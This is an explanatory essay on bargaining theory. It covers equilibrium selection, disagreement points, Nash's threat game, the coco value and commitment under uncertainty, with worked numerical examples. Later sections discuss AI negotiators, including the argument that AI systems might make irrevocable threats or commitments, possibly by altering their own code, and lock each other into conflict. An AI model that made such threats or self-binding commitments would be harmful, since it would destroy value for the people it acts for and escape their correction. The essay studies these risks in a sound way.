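# Safe Pareto improvements and the incentives created by threats and fallback offers in bargaining

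## Bargaining and the problem of choosing among equilibria

Bargaining is how parties who could all gain from a deal decide which deal to make, as when states negotiate borders, firms negotiate prices, or litigants negotiate settlements. The parties disagree about which deal is best, and if each holds out for its own favourite, they can end up in a war or a lawsuit that all of them would have preferred to avoid. One response is to look for a rule that identifies the right deal. Another is to make a failure to agree less harmful, without trying to resolve the dispute over which deal to make. Safe Pareto improvements take this second approach. They are changes to how parties bargain that leave each party at least as well off as it would have been without the change, however the parties would otherwise have bargained. Their value depends largely on how hard it is to find a rule that identifies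 the right deal.

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern first formulated it in general terms in 1944, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory*. A game has players, strategies (complete plans of action) for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers measuring how much each player values each outcome.

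### The Costly War game

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* (Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2024) uses an example in which two nations, Aliceland (Alice) and Bobbesia (Bob), must divide a territory worth 100 units. Any division is possible. If they fail to agree, they fight a war in which each loses 50 units in expectation. If we read this as a net loss, the disagreement point, which is the pair of payoffs they get without an agreement, is (−50, −50).

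A Pareto improvement is a change that leaves every party at least as well off, and it is strict if someone gains. Every full division of the territory is a strict Pareto improvement on war. Even if Alice takes everything, Bob gets 0 instead of −50. An outcome is efficient if it has no strict Pareto improvement. The efficient outcomes form the Pareto frontier, which in this game is the set of all splits that add up to 100.

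Communication lines between the two nations close before the bargaining, so each side makes its commitment without knowing the other's. A commitment is a choice that a side cannot later take back. In the simplest version, each side commits to a demand. If the demands add up to 100 or less, each side gets what it demanded. Otherwise, they go to war.

In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. Suppose Alice demands 60 and Bob demands 40. If Alice demanded less, she would give away territory, and if she demanded more, she would cause a war. So 60 is her best reply to 40, and by the same reasoning 40 is Bob's best reply to 60. The same is true of every pair of demands that adds up to exactly 100, so each of these pairs is an equilibrium. No other pair of fixed demands is. If the total is below 100, either player can do better by demanding more, and if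 it is above 100, either can do better by backing down to what the other has left.

War is therefore never a stable outcome of this game, but every efficient split is. The equilibrium selection problem is how to settle on one of several stable outcomes when the parties rank them differently.

Now suppose Alice demands 60 and Bob demands 70. The demands add up to 130 and war follows, but both demands can be reasonable given what each player expected. Suppose Alice thought that Bob would demand either 40 or 50. Asking for 50 is safe. Asking for 60 gets her 60 if Bob demands 40 and −50 if he demands 50. If she gives the lower demand probability p, asking for 60 has an expected payoff of 60p − 50(1 − p), which exceeds 50 when p is above 10/11, or about 91%. Bob, who thinks Alice will demand either 30 or 50, should ask for 70 if he gives the lower figure a probability above 5/6. In general, with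 a safe demand s, an ambitious demand h and a disagreement payoff d, the ambitious demand is worth making when the probability that the other side makes the lower demand is above (s − d)/(h − d). A milder war raises d and lowers this threshold, which makes ambitious demands easier to justify.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, call this kind of failure miscoordination, in which each player uses a strategy from some efficient equilibrium, but the strategies do not belong to the same one. To study it, they use subjective equilibrium instead of assuming that play reaches a Nash equilibrium. In a subjective equilibrium, such as the war between 60 and 70, each player does what is best given its own beliefs, which may be wrong.

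Macé and colleagues suggest how both players could be so confident that the other will yield. Alice might believe that Bob has adopted a policy of conceding only to an opponent who insists on the whole territory or war. Insisting on the whole territory is then her best choice, and if Bob believes the same about her, they fight. This belief is extreme but not arbitrary, because, as DiGiovanni and colleagues point out for a similar game, such a policy appeals to the player who adopts it. It exploits opponents who give way and avoids a clash with those who never will.

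### Chicken

The same structure can be shown in a table with four cells. In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash. *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) gives a version in which two countries dispute a seaway opened by melting ice. Once the options that neither side would choose are removed, each country can assert its claim by diplomatic announcement or by sending its navy. The first number in each cell is Alice's payoff and the second is Bob's.

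| | Bob announces | Bob sends navy |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice announces** | 2, 2 | 0, 5 |
| **Alice sends navy** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

There are two equilibria in fixed strategies, and in each one country sends its navy and the other gives way. Each country prefers the equilibrium in which it sends its own navy. Sending the navy is the better choice for a country that thinks the other will merely announce with a probability above 10/13 (about 77%). If both countries think this, both send their navies and they fight.

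In a third equilibrium, each country sends its navy with probability 3/13, which makes the other indifferent between its two options. War then breaks out about 5% of the time, and each country's expected payoff is about 1.5, less than the 2 each would get if both announced.

The two countries also cannot simply sign a treaty that satisfies both. Sauerberg and Oesterheld observe that if each country believes it is likely to get 5, or wants to appear to believe it, no outcome matches both expectations.

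### Whether rationality can pick the equilibrium

John Nash's original case for his equilibrium concept started from something close to the idea that sufficiently rational players will work out how to play. *Strategic equilibrium* (van Damme, 2002) sets out the argument. If there is a unique rational way to play and all players know it, then no player can have a reason to depart from it, so it must be a Nash equilibrium. The argument assumes uniqueness. In a game with many equilibria, it shows that a complete theory of rational play would have to recommend one of them, but it doesn't show which.

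Common knowledge that everyone is rational does not narrow down the possible outcomes either. In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce each studied what such knowledge implies. The method deletes every strategy that is not a best reply to any belief the player could hold, then repeats the deletion on what remains. In the Costly War game it deletes nothing, because each demand x between 0 and 100 is the best reply to a demand of 100 − x. Common knowledge of rationality is therefore consistent even with both players demanding the whole territory.

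John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten made the most ambitious attempt to close the gap in their 1988 book, *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games*, which sets out a procedure for selecting one equilibrium in each game. Two of its criteria are payoff dominance, which favours an equilibrium that is better for everyone, and risk dominance, which favours the equilibrium that is safer to play when one is unsure what the other side will do. Payoff dominance cannot help in a bargaining problem, because the players rank the efficient equilibria differently. In a two-by-two game, risk dominance multiplies what each player would lose by deviating alone from an equilibrium, and favours the equilibrium with the larger product. In the seaway table, the country with the navy would lose 3 and the country giving way would lose 10, so the product is 30, and it is also 30 for the mirror-image equilibrium.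 A rule that treats the players alike must then select the third equilibrium, which has a 5% chance of war.

The theory also has problems in easier games. Some games can be reduced to a single equilibrium by repeatedly discarding strategies that never do better than some other strategy and sometimes do worse. *On Dominance Solvable Games and Equilibrium Selection Theories* (van Damme, 1990) proved that Harsanyi and Selten's solution need not be that equilibrium. Human players do not reliably follow the theory either. In the two-by-two coordination experiment of *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium*, payoff dominance and risk dominance favoured the same equilibrium, but only half of the subjects chose the corresponding strategy.

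In *Equilibrium Selection and Consistency*, Norde, Potters and colleagues (1996) proved that no general rule for selecting among equilibria can meet three requirements together. A player alone in a game should maximise its payoff. Some solution should exist for the games in question. The solution should also be consistent, meaning that if some players are bound to do what it prescribes for them, its prescription for the remaining players is still a solution of the smaller game they are left with. The result holds for finite games with randomised strategies and for a broad class of games with continuous strategies.

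Sauerberg and Oesterheld cite the result when they call equilibrium selection "unsolved and arguably unsolvable". This claim is slightly stronger than the theorem supports. Consistency is a reasonable requirement but not an essential one, and two parties could adopt a rule for the one game they are playing without caring how it extends to others. But they would have to bargain over the rule, because it decides who gets what.

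### Why greater intelligence need not help

Much of the recent work on this problem concerns AI systems that might one day negotiate for people or states. Macé and colleagues doubt the common hope that intelligence will solve the problem for such systems. They argue that bargaining skill does not automatically come with the other abilities that make a system intelligent, and that even arbitrarily capable agents might start from different prior beliefs or take different shortcuts when a full calculation is infeasible. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) describe what this could mean for designers. Most research has aimed to compute or learn some equilibrium, without much attention to which one. If each player then plays its part of whichever equilibrium is slightly better for itself, the combined result may be neither an equilibrium nor a good outcome.

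Choosing among equilibria is harder when players interact repeatedly, because threats of future punishment can sustain a huge range of equilibrium payoffs, as shown by a family of results known as the folk theorem. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment*, an essay from the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation, illustrates this with a repeated asymmetric Chicken game. Taking turns would give the players average payoffs of 1.75 and 0.5, while a different schedule would give them equal payoffs. The second player might ask for still more, arguing that it can hurt the first player more than the first can hurt it.

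A player can avoid war by waiting to see the other side's demand before choosing, but the other side can exploit this. If Alice knows that Bob will look first, she can lock in a demand of 99, and Bob's best reply is to demand 1. Bob may well prefer to commit without looking and risk war. Rational players also need to share more than a standard of rationality to predict each other by introspection. Two careful reasoners can still differ in how they model the game and in which evidence they consider relevant, and a small difference in either could be enough to lead one to demand 50 and the other 60.

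Differences in prior beliefs can cause harm even when both sides act sensibly given their own beliefs. The essay on prior selection gives an example involving a threat, illustrated here with hypothetical numbers. Suppose the target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 if the threat were carried out, and is unsure whether the threatener has really committed to acting. The target should give in if it thinks the chance of commitment is above 20%. The threatener believes the target puts this chance at 40%, so it expects surrender and commits itself. The target actually puts the chance at 10% and refuses, so the threatener carries out the threat, which is the worst outcome for both. If they had shared a prior, the threatener would have foreseen the refusal and never made the threat. Standard models of private information assume a shared prior, but agents built separately by different developers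 have no particular reason to have one.

### Disagreement about what is fair

People often settle bargains by appeal to fairness. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, examined when that works. They describe a fairness norm by a welfare function, a formula that scores each outcome by the payoffs of all the players. Their main example is a game in which two people want to attend the same concert but differ over the composer. If they end up at different concerts both get nothing. The game is asymmetric, and three respectable norms point three ways:

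| Outcome | Alice | Bob | What it maximises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose Bach | 4 | 1 | The sum of payoffs (utilitarian) |
| Both choose Stravinsky | 2 | 2 | The payoff of the worse-off player (egalitarian) |
| A shared coin toss decides | 3 | 1.5 | The product of payoffs (Nash) |

The researchers then trained simple learning agents with algorithms designed to produce cooperation, and paired agents from separate training runs. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and a similar grid game, which have only one obvious way to cooperate, these pairs typically cooperated. In two asymmetric bargaining games, performance fell slightly when both agents optimised the same welfare function, and sharply when they optimised different ones. These were small agents in toy environments, so the result is best taken as showing that the mechanism exists. It provides little evidence of how often the mechanism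 would affect more capable negotiators.

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues gave an agent a set of acceptable norms and had it draw another norm from the set when it noticed that its partner was following a different one. These agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no norm in common. But an agent that accepts both the utilitarian and a more egalitarian norm ends up following the egalitarian one whenever its partner accepts nothing else. Because a partner can exploit this flexibility, each side has a reason to keep its own set small, and the two sets may then have no norm in common.

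### The case that conventions settle most of it

Baliga and Sjöström set out the classic argument for optimism in *Bargaining and War* (2013). The Coase theorem suggests that rational agents who negotiate freely will reach the outcome with the largest total surplus, which would seem to exclude war. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the parties can make unrestricted side-payments and have complete information. The Costly War game satisfies both assumptions, since any split is possible and each side knows the other's payoffs. But the two sides do not negotiate freely, because they bind themselves before they talk. Whether the argument applies to a real dispute therefore depends a good deal on how early the parties commit.

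In the 1950s, the economist Thomas Schelling argued that players who cannot derive a unique answer may still settle on one that stands out, because each expects the other to choose it. He called such answers focal points. A focal point could be an even split, a river on the map or the terms of the last treaty. In the Costly War game, it is 50–50. Stastny and colleagues note that in symmetric games, every impartial welfare function selects the same solution, provided the players can toss a coin that both of them see. In the seaway dispute, a coin toss over who sends the navy gives each country 2.5 on average and never leads to war. Norms also help in asymmetric games by ruling out unreasonable demands. For example, if one equilibrium gives payoffs of (15, 10) and another gives (1, 11), no impartial norm would select the second.

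Critics commenting on the essay on prior selection also argued that if the parties behind the agents can agree on a welfare function, they can presumably coordinate the rest as well, so the problem arises only for agents that do not know whom they are dealing with. This objection has some force, because both sides want to avoid a clash and talking before anyone commits helps a great deal. The reply in the same discussion was that an agent can know a lot about its partner and still face coordination problems.

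Focal points are weakest where the parties' positions differ, as they usually do. If war in the Costly War game instead cost Alice 20 and Bob 80, an equal split of the territory would still be 50–50, but one could also argue that the two should gain equally compared with war. That rule gives Alice 80 and Bob 20, a gain of 100 each. Nash's bargaining solution, the best-known formula for dividing a surplus, gives the same division. Both rules are simple and impartial, and each player will find a different one obvious. Under the equal-gains rule, anything that makes war worse for Bob also increases Alice's share, even though no war takes place.

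## How fallback outcomes reward threats

The deal a party can get depends partly on what would happen without one, which is called the disagreement point. A buyer who can easily walk away pays less, and a country that would suffer badly in a war concedes more. A party can therefore get a better deal by changing the disagreement point, for example by making conflict worse for the other side.

### How the disagreement point sets the division

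*The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950) asks what two highly rational bargainers of equal skill should each expect to get when they know each other's preferences. The answer rests on four conditions, summarised in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994). No other available deal may be better for both players. If the two are in identical positions, they must get the same. The scale used to measure each player's payoffs must not affect which deal is chosen. And removing some of the deals the players did not choose must not change their choice. The only rule that meets all four conditions is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two players' gains over the disagreement point.

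The proof starts by rescaling the payoffs so that disagreement gives each player 0 and the deal with the largest product gives each player 1. No available deal can then have payoffs that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between such a deal and (1, 1) would give a larger product than (1, 1). All the available deals therefore fit inside a symmetric square with (1, 1) in the middle of its outer edge. If every point in the square were available, the first two conditions would select (1, 1). Removing the unavailable points does not change that choice.

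In the Costly War game, let x be Alice's share of the territory and let d1 and d2 be the disagreement payoffs of Alice and Bob. Alice gains x − d1 from a deal and Bob gains 100 − x − d2. These gains always add up to 100 − d1 − d2, and the product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal. Setting them equal gives

x = (100 + d1 − d2)/2

as long as the result lies between 0 and 100. With a disagreement point of (−50, −50), Alice gets 50.

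Now suppose Alice can acquire weapons that would raise Bob's loss from war to 80 and her own to 60. Making war worse for both of them moves the disagreement point to (−60, −80) and raises her share of the territory by 10 units, to 60.

The split depends only on the difference between the two disagreement payoffs. A measure that would lower Alice's war payoff by c and Bob's by h raises her share by (h − c)/2, so she gains whenever it would hurt Bob more than her. If each side lost 1,000 in a war, the split would still be 50–50, so under this formula neither has a reason to keep war mild. Bob has the same incentive, and if he acquires the same weapons, the disagreement point becomes (−90, −90) and the split returns to 50–50. Neither can gain by staying unarmed, since an unarmed side facing an armed one gets only 40.

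Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases in which neither bargainer can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent, so it leaves out threats to harm the other side.

### Nash's game with chosen threats

Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, removed this restriction by making the disagreement point something that the players choose. Luce and Raiffa (1957), in a survey of game theory, describe the game move by move:

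1. Each player commits to a threat, which is what it will do if there is no deal. Neither sees the other's choice.
2. Both players learn the threats, which together fix the disagreement point.
3. Each player names a demand without seeing the other's.
4. If some available deal satisfies both demands, each player gets what it demanded. If not, both carry out their threats.

Suppose both players expect the later bargain to follow Nash's 1950 solution. Each will then choose the threat that leads to the best final deal for itself. Because that deal is efficient, any change that improves it for one player makes it worse for the other, so the choice of threats is purely competitive. Each player has a threat that guarantees it a certain final payoff whatever the other threatens, and the two guaranteed payoffs together form an efficient deal. Both players demand their guaranteed payoffs, and because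 these demands are compatible, nobody carries out a threat.

Luce and Raiffa give an example in which a threat changes the deal without any fighting. Alice chooses a row, Bob chooses a column, and they can also agree on any lottery over the cells.

| | Bob plays left | Bob plays right |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice plays up** | 1, 4 | −1, −4 |
| **Alice plays down** | −4, −1 | 4, 1 |

Acting alone, neither player can guarantee an average payoff above 0. If we take (0, 0) as the disagreement point, the two positions look equal and each player gets 2.5. But Bob can threaten to play left. If Alice answers with up, Bob gets 4, the most he could hope for. If she answers with down, the result is (−4, −1). With that as the disagreement point, Nash's solution again gives her 1 and Bob 4.

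The game assumes that players can make enforceable agreements and irrevocable threats, as Harsanyi described it in the seminar that Kuhn and colleagues recorded. Without this assumption, Alice's extra weapons might not help her, because if talks failed she would rather fight the war in which she loses 50 than the one in which she loses 60. Both players choose their threats at the same time, so there is no race to commit first.

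Its weakest point is the third move. Once the players know the threats, they face the same equilibrium selection problem as in the Costly War game. Nash selected one equilibrium by "smoothing" the game, so that a slightly excessive demand would not cause an abrupt loss, and then letting the smoothing shrink to zero. Luce and Raiffa accepted the mathematics but doubted that it would matter to the players. They thought the game has a solution only if the players are already committed to Nash's solution, much as they might be to an arbitrator's ruling. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) develop a suggestion that Nash made but did not pursue, which they argue gives the selection a stronger justification. They also find that enforcing threats is much less of a problem when the players meet repeatedly. But bargainers who have not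 accepted this reasoning can still make incompatible demands.

### When the parties fail to agree

If demands sometimes clash, the players sometimes carry out their threats. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a clash in the Costly War game, whatever the disagreement point, and that otherwise the two divide the territory by the formula. Without weapons, each expects 0.9 × 50 − 0.1 × 50 = 40. If Alice alone arms, she expects 0.9 × 60 − 0.1 × 60 = 48 and Bob expects 0.9 × 40 − 0.1 × 80 = 28. The full set of expected payoffs is:

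| | Bob does not arm | Bob arms |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice does not arm** | 40, 40 | 28, 48 |
| **Alice arms** | 48, 28 | 36, 36 |

Each side does better by arming, whatever the other does, so both arm and end up with 36 instead of 40. They divide the territory as they would have if neither had armed, but the war that breaks out one time in ten is much worse. The incentive to arm disappears only when the chance of war reaches one half.

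A worse war may make people more careful and clashes rarer, but the effect may be too small to offset the added harm. Raising the harm from war from 50 to 90 raises the confidence Alice needs to demand 60 instead of a safe 50 only from about 91% to about 93%. For the two to be as well off armed as unarmed, the chance of a clash would have to fall from 10% to about 7%.

*The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) argues that a threat can deter however large it is, as long as the target believes it, because a threat that works never has to be carried out. This holds only if the threat is certain to work. Schelling also considers cases where a player may make a mistake or misjudge the other's payoffs. The threatener must then weigh what it would lose if it fully committed to a threat and the target ignored it.

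### Threats, warnings and outside options

People use the word "threat" for several things that affect bargaining differently. Schelling defines a threat as a declaration that a party will, in some contingency, do something it would clearly prefer not to do if that contingency arose. If the party would want to do it anyway, he calls the declaration a warning. A landowner who promises to shoot a trespasser is making a threat, while one who says the police are on their way is giving a warning. A firm that says it will match a competitor's price cut is usually giving a warning too. A warning conveys true information and can benefit both sides.

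A threat in this sense need not hurt the target more than the threatener. Luce and Raiffa had described threats with the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me". Schelling replies that a target who believes the commitment compares only its own payoffs when deciding what to do. Relative losses matter in Nash's game because the threatener there is trying to shift the point from which the parties will bargain, rather than insisting on one particular outcome, and how far the deal moves depends on the relative damage.

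An outside option is something a party can do instead of making the deal, such as selling to someone else. Suppose two firms can earn 100 together and nothing apart, so the formula gives each 50. If the first firm finds another contract worth 30 to it, its share rises to 65. If it instead finds a free way to inflict a loss of 30 on the second firm, its share rises to the same 65.

An outside option can also be modeled as only setting a minimum for what its holder gets from the deal. The contract worth 30 would then change nothing, because the first firm already gets 50. Ray and Vohra (2024) derive a treatment like this from axioms for the threats that coalitions of bargainers can make. In their solution, these threats limit the possible deals but, unlike disagreement payoffs, are not subtracted from the parties' payoffs. The choice of model therefore partly determines whether an alternative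 changes the deal or only limits it.

These categories are hard to tell apart in practice. If Alice stakes her reputation on fighting, she really would prefer to fight after a refusal, so her statement looks like a warning. Schelling deals with this by separating the act that changes her incentives from the act that tells Bob about the change. To recognise the threat, Bob has to know what she would have preferred before she bound herself. Strikes can be similarly hard to classify. Schelling counts a costly strike over a few cents as a threat, but some workers may prefer staying at home to working for the wage on offer, and an employer cannot easily tell which is the case. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, an essay about giving agents harmless goals for threateners to target, Baumann also finds it quite difficult to distinguish threats from mutually beneficial trade.

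### Ignoring threats

A threat benefits the person making it only if the target responds, so a target might adopt a policy of never responding. Suppose Bob always demands 50, whatever weapons Alice has. If Alice knows this before she arms, she has no reason to acquire weapons, because they will gain her nothing. Schelling notes that a person who seems too obstinate to heed a threat, or unable to understand it, may deter the threat altogether, and that real obstinacy or ignorance may work best because it is more convincing. Targets can also deter threats by being out of reach. Schelling suggests a law, which he admits may be impractical, that would immediately confine the friends and relatives of anyone kidnapped, so that the kidnapper would have nobody to ask for a ransom.

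Timing is crucial because if Alice has already armed and irrevocably demanded 60, Bob's demand of 50 starts a war that leaves him with −80, when he could have had 40 by accepting. If he isn't sure whether her demand is final, holding out for 50 is worthwhile in that encounter only if he thinks she is more than 12/13 (about 92%) likely to settle for it. Schelling likewise argues that obstinacy in general has to be visible before the threatener commits, and that both sides lose if it fails to persuade the threatener.

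A threatener can also commit itself because it misjudges the target, as in the earlier example where the target would lose 20 by giving in and 100 if the threatener acted. A target that always gives in loses 20 for each threat it receives, while one that always refuses loses 100 for each threat that someone makes and carries out despite its policy. If threateners always act when refused, a target loses less by refusing only if its policy prevents more than 80% of the threats. Preventing that many is plausible when potential threateners can observe the policy and trust what they see. It is much less plausible among strangers, or when some threateners have committed themselves without finding out whom they face.

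Committing not to give in may also provoke retaliation. Baumann calls such a commitment "threatener-hostile" because it lowers what threateners can expect to gain, and they may punish agents that make it in order to discourage the practice. Baumann thinks the policy might still be valuable despite this risk. Anyone using it also needs a workable definition of a threat. If Bob treats every demand above 50 as a threat, his policy is simply a commitment to his own favourite split.

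### Building threats into the solution

Another approach is to accept that threats influence the deal and calculate their effect in advance. Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, do this with the cooperative-competitive (coco) value, which applies to two players who can make binding agreements and pay each other money.

Kalai and Kalai divide the game into two parts. In the cooperative part, both players receive the average of their payoffs in each outcome, so their interests are the same. In the competitive part, each receives half the difference between its own payoff and the other's, so one player's gain is the other's loss. A player's coco value is the highest payoff available in the cooperative part plus the payoff that player can guarantee itself in the competitive part. Alice's share can be written in the same form, as 50 + (d1 − d2)/2.

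In their main example, two hot-dog sellers each choose between an airport with demand for 40 hot dogs and a beach with demand for 100. If both choose the same place, they split the demand. The first seller earns $1 per hot dog and the second earns $2.

| | Second seller at airport | Second seller at beach |
|---|---|---|
| **First seller at airport** | 20, 40 | 40, 200 |
| **First seller at beach** | 100, 80 | 50, 100 |

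The largest total is 240, with the first seller at the airport and the second at the beach, so the cooperative part gives each 120. In the competitive part, both go to the beach, where the second seller earns 50 more than the first. Half of this difference is 25, so the coco value is 95 for the first seller and 145 for the second. The first seller goes to the airport, earns 40 and receives a payment of 55 from the second. Without a deal, going to the beach is in each seller's own interest, so the fallback here is closer to a warning than to a threat.

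Kalai and Kalai's *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) points out that when side payments are possible, the solutions of Nash, Raiffa and Selten all give this value. It is also the only value that satisfies a short list of axioms, one of which is that giving a player an extra strategy never lowers that player's value. Kalai and Kalai defend this axiom by arguing that an arbitrator should not punish players for revealing more options, because more options allow a larger total payoff.

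This defence works for productive options but not for purely destructive ones. Suppose Alice can either do nothing, which gives both players 0, or burn Bob's crops, which costs her 10 and him 30. The best total is 0 and Alice can force an advantage of 20, so the coco value is 10 for her and −10 for Bob. An arbitrator who followed it would order Bob to pay Alice 10 for leaving his crops alone, even though the option to burn them never increases the total. Such a rule also gives people a reason to acquire destructive options before bargaining begins. Baumann argues that making extortion more attractive is bad in expectation for most agents, because threats destroy value overall. Threat-resistant bargaining rules, such as the ROSE value, aim to divide the gains without rewarding threats.

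The best argument for counting threats is that a party with a strong one might otherwise refuse to take part. Kalai and Kalai want players to use arbitration voluntarily, and Alice will not accept a ruling that gives her less than she could extract on her own. But this argument assumes that she can commit to the threat and that Bob will give in to it. If he can credibly refuse, the threat does not strengthen her position, and the arbitrator need not count it.

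Luce and Raiffa discuss a case by the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite that shows how much can depend on the choice of fallback. Luke plays the piano and Matthew the trumpet in neighbouring flats with thin walls, during the same hour each evening. Each most prefers to play alone and next prefers that the other play alone. Luke's worst outcome is that both play, while Matthew's is silence. Raiffa's method puts each man's payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, lets them compete for relative advantage, and then improves the result for both while preserving that advantage. The fallback is that both play, and Matthew gets 16 of every 23 evenings. If the fallback were silence, the same calculation would give Matthew 11 and Luke 12.

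## What commitments can and cannot achieve

A threat or a final demand works only if the other side believes it. Bargainers therefore look for ways to bind themselves, such as contracts, public promises or agents with strict instructions. A party that binds itself first can get the terms it wants, but if both parties bind themselves without knowing what the other has chosen, they can end up in conflict.

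### Binding oneself first

Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) describes a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house worth $20,000 to them. The seller knows what the house is worth to the buyer and won't believe that $16,000 is the limit. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, which is more than the house is worth to them. A seller who knows about the bet can do no better than accept $16,000, so the buyer gains by making some of their own options worse.

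The bet only works if it is hard to undo. The seller could offer the third party a small sum to cancel it, and threaten to sell at $16,000 if the third party refuses. The third party would win nothing by refusing, so it should take the money. Other commitments rely on politics or reputation. Union leaders who expect an offer of $1.60 may persuade their members that $2 is achievable, so that they would lose their positions if they settled for less. A government may negotiate under a law that its legislature can't change in time. In each case the other side has to see the commitment, or the party making it gives up flexibility and gains nothing.

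To show the effect of timing, Schelling imagines a culture in which everyone treats the words "cross my heart" as absolutely binding. If both sides know the worst terms the other would accept, the first to make a firm offer wins, because the other can only accept or refuse it. If they bargain by letter, however, an offer binds its sender on signing, but the other side learns of it only when the letter arrives. Both may then sign incompatible offers, and there is no sale. Being hard to reach can be an advantage, since an offer cannot deter someone who has not received it from committing to their own.

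### When both sides try to commit

The exchange of letters has the same structure as the Costly War game, where each side chooses its demand without seeing the other's. Crawford (1982), in *A Theory of Disagreement in Bargaining*, asked whether rational players would risk conflict in this way when their commitments might not hold. In Crawford's model, two players simultaneously decide whether to attempt a commitment and how much to demand. If their demands clash, each privately learns how much it would lose by backing down, and then decides whether to do so. There are usually equilibria without conflict when large losses from backing down are likely, but every equilibrium carries some risk of conflict when such losses are unlikely enough.

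Dutta (2011), in *Bargaining with uncertain commitment*, reproduces this counterintuitive result in a simpler model that shows why it happens. Two players divide 100 units and get nothing if they fail to agree. If their demands clash, each player independently has a probability q of being stuck, meaning that the penalty for backing down exceeds the whole prize. Otherwise there is no penalty. A player who backs down takes what the other offered, and if both back down, they also split whatever is left over.

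Suppose q is 20% and both players plan to demand 50. If Alice demands 60 instead, there are four possibilities:

| Who is stuck | Probability | Alice's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Only Alice | 16% | 60 |
| Only Bob | 16% | 50 |
| Neither | 64% | 55 |
| Both | 4% | 0 |

Her average payoff is 52.8, so the even split is not an equilibrium. She gains by demanding more because doing so seldom leads to conflict. If q were 80%, the same demand would give her only about 20, and she would do better to ask for 50. Dutta proves that every equilibrium involves some risk of conflict whenever q is below one half. In one equilibrium with q at 20%, both players demand 60 and each gets 48 on average. A high q makes an equilibrium without conflict possible but does not guarantee that outcome. With q at 80%, there is also an equilibrium in which both players demand 90 and fail to agree 64% of the time.

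Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen (2008) reached a more pessimistic result. In their model, an attempt to commit has a small cost and succeeds with a fixed probability. A player whose attempt fails has to give way to one whose attempt succeeded. Suppose attempts succeed 80% of the time, and two players with no working commitments split the 100 units equally. If both committed to 50, either could skip committing, save the cost and still get 50. But if Bob doesn't commit, Alice should commit to claiming everything, which gives her 90 on average. If Bob also claims everything, she gets nothing when his attempt succeeds. When it fails, she gets 50 if she has not committed and an average of 90 if she has. Averaged over both cases, claiming everything raises her payoff from 10 to 18. Both players therefore claim everything, and 64% of the time both attempts succeed and they end in conflict.

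If commitments never failed, Alice would gain nothing by committing against Bob if he had claimed everything. There would then be two equilibria in which one player takes everything, and a third in which both players randomise and conflict is likely.

Dutta objects that it is hard to see why a failed commitment would force someone to back down regardless of what the other player does. If neither player is stuck and one backs down, the other has a clear incentive to hold out. The results also change when the cost of backing down can take any value in a continuous range. If both players face the same cost and learn it almost exactly after a clash, Dutta finds no conflict in equilibrium. A greedier demand leaves the opponent less to gain from conceding, which makes the opponent more likely to hold out. Whether the ability to commit leads to conflict thus depends heavily on how commitments bind.

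The effect of commitments also depends on the number of parties and the voting rule. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* models players who can declare in advance that they will reject anything below a chosen amount. There is always an inefficient equilibrium if a deal needs unanimous approval, but every equilibrium is efficient under any majority rule, presumably because the others can leave out a player who asks for too much.

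People can also do better than the more pessimistic models predict. Chlaß and Miettinen (2026), in *Commitment in sequential bargaining*, studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes a division and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. In late rounds, players wasted almost nothing when they could commit beforehand, but still wasted a significant amount in the ordinary game. Reciprocity and a concern for equal opportunity are consistent with this pattern. This is encouraging for people who play repeatedly, but the experiment did not test the one-off blind commitments of the letter example.

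### Commitment races

If the side that commits first wins, both sides want to commit early. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this incentive could lead advanced AI systems to bind themselves before they have thought enough. The argument concerns agents that choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how a situation came about. Such an agent will make a threat whenever it expects to benefit, and will usually give in to a credible threat even if the threatener created the situation out of malice. Whoever commits first can therefore control what the other does.

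An agent can get the advantage of committing first, even if it commits later in time, by fixing its policy before it works out what the other agent will do. The other's policy then cannot influence it. Thinking longer would help both agents avoid a clash, but each may lose bargaining power by doing so. Kokotajlo gives the example of two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullying. One counts any demand above Nash's bargaining solution as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained. When they meet years later, these resolutions lock them into a war.

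One objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies that AI systems might make far stronger commitments by altering their own code, and that some of these systems might be harder to retaliate against. He offers this argument tentatively and is not certain that the problem is big.

A common proposal is to demand a fair share and reject unfair demands just often enough to make them unprofitable. Suppose Bob considers 50 fair in the Costly War game, where war gives each side −50. If Alice demands 60, he accepts with a probability just below 10/11. Her expected payoff is then slightly below 50, so she would do better to ask for 50. Even if Alice has already committed to 60, Bob loses little by following this policy, since he expects about 32, compared with 40 if he always gave in.

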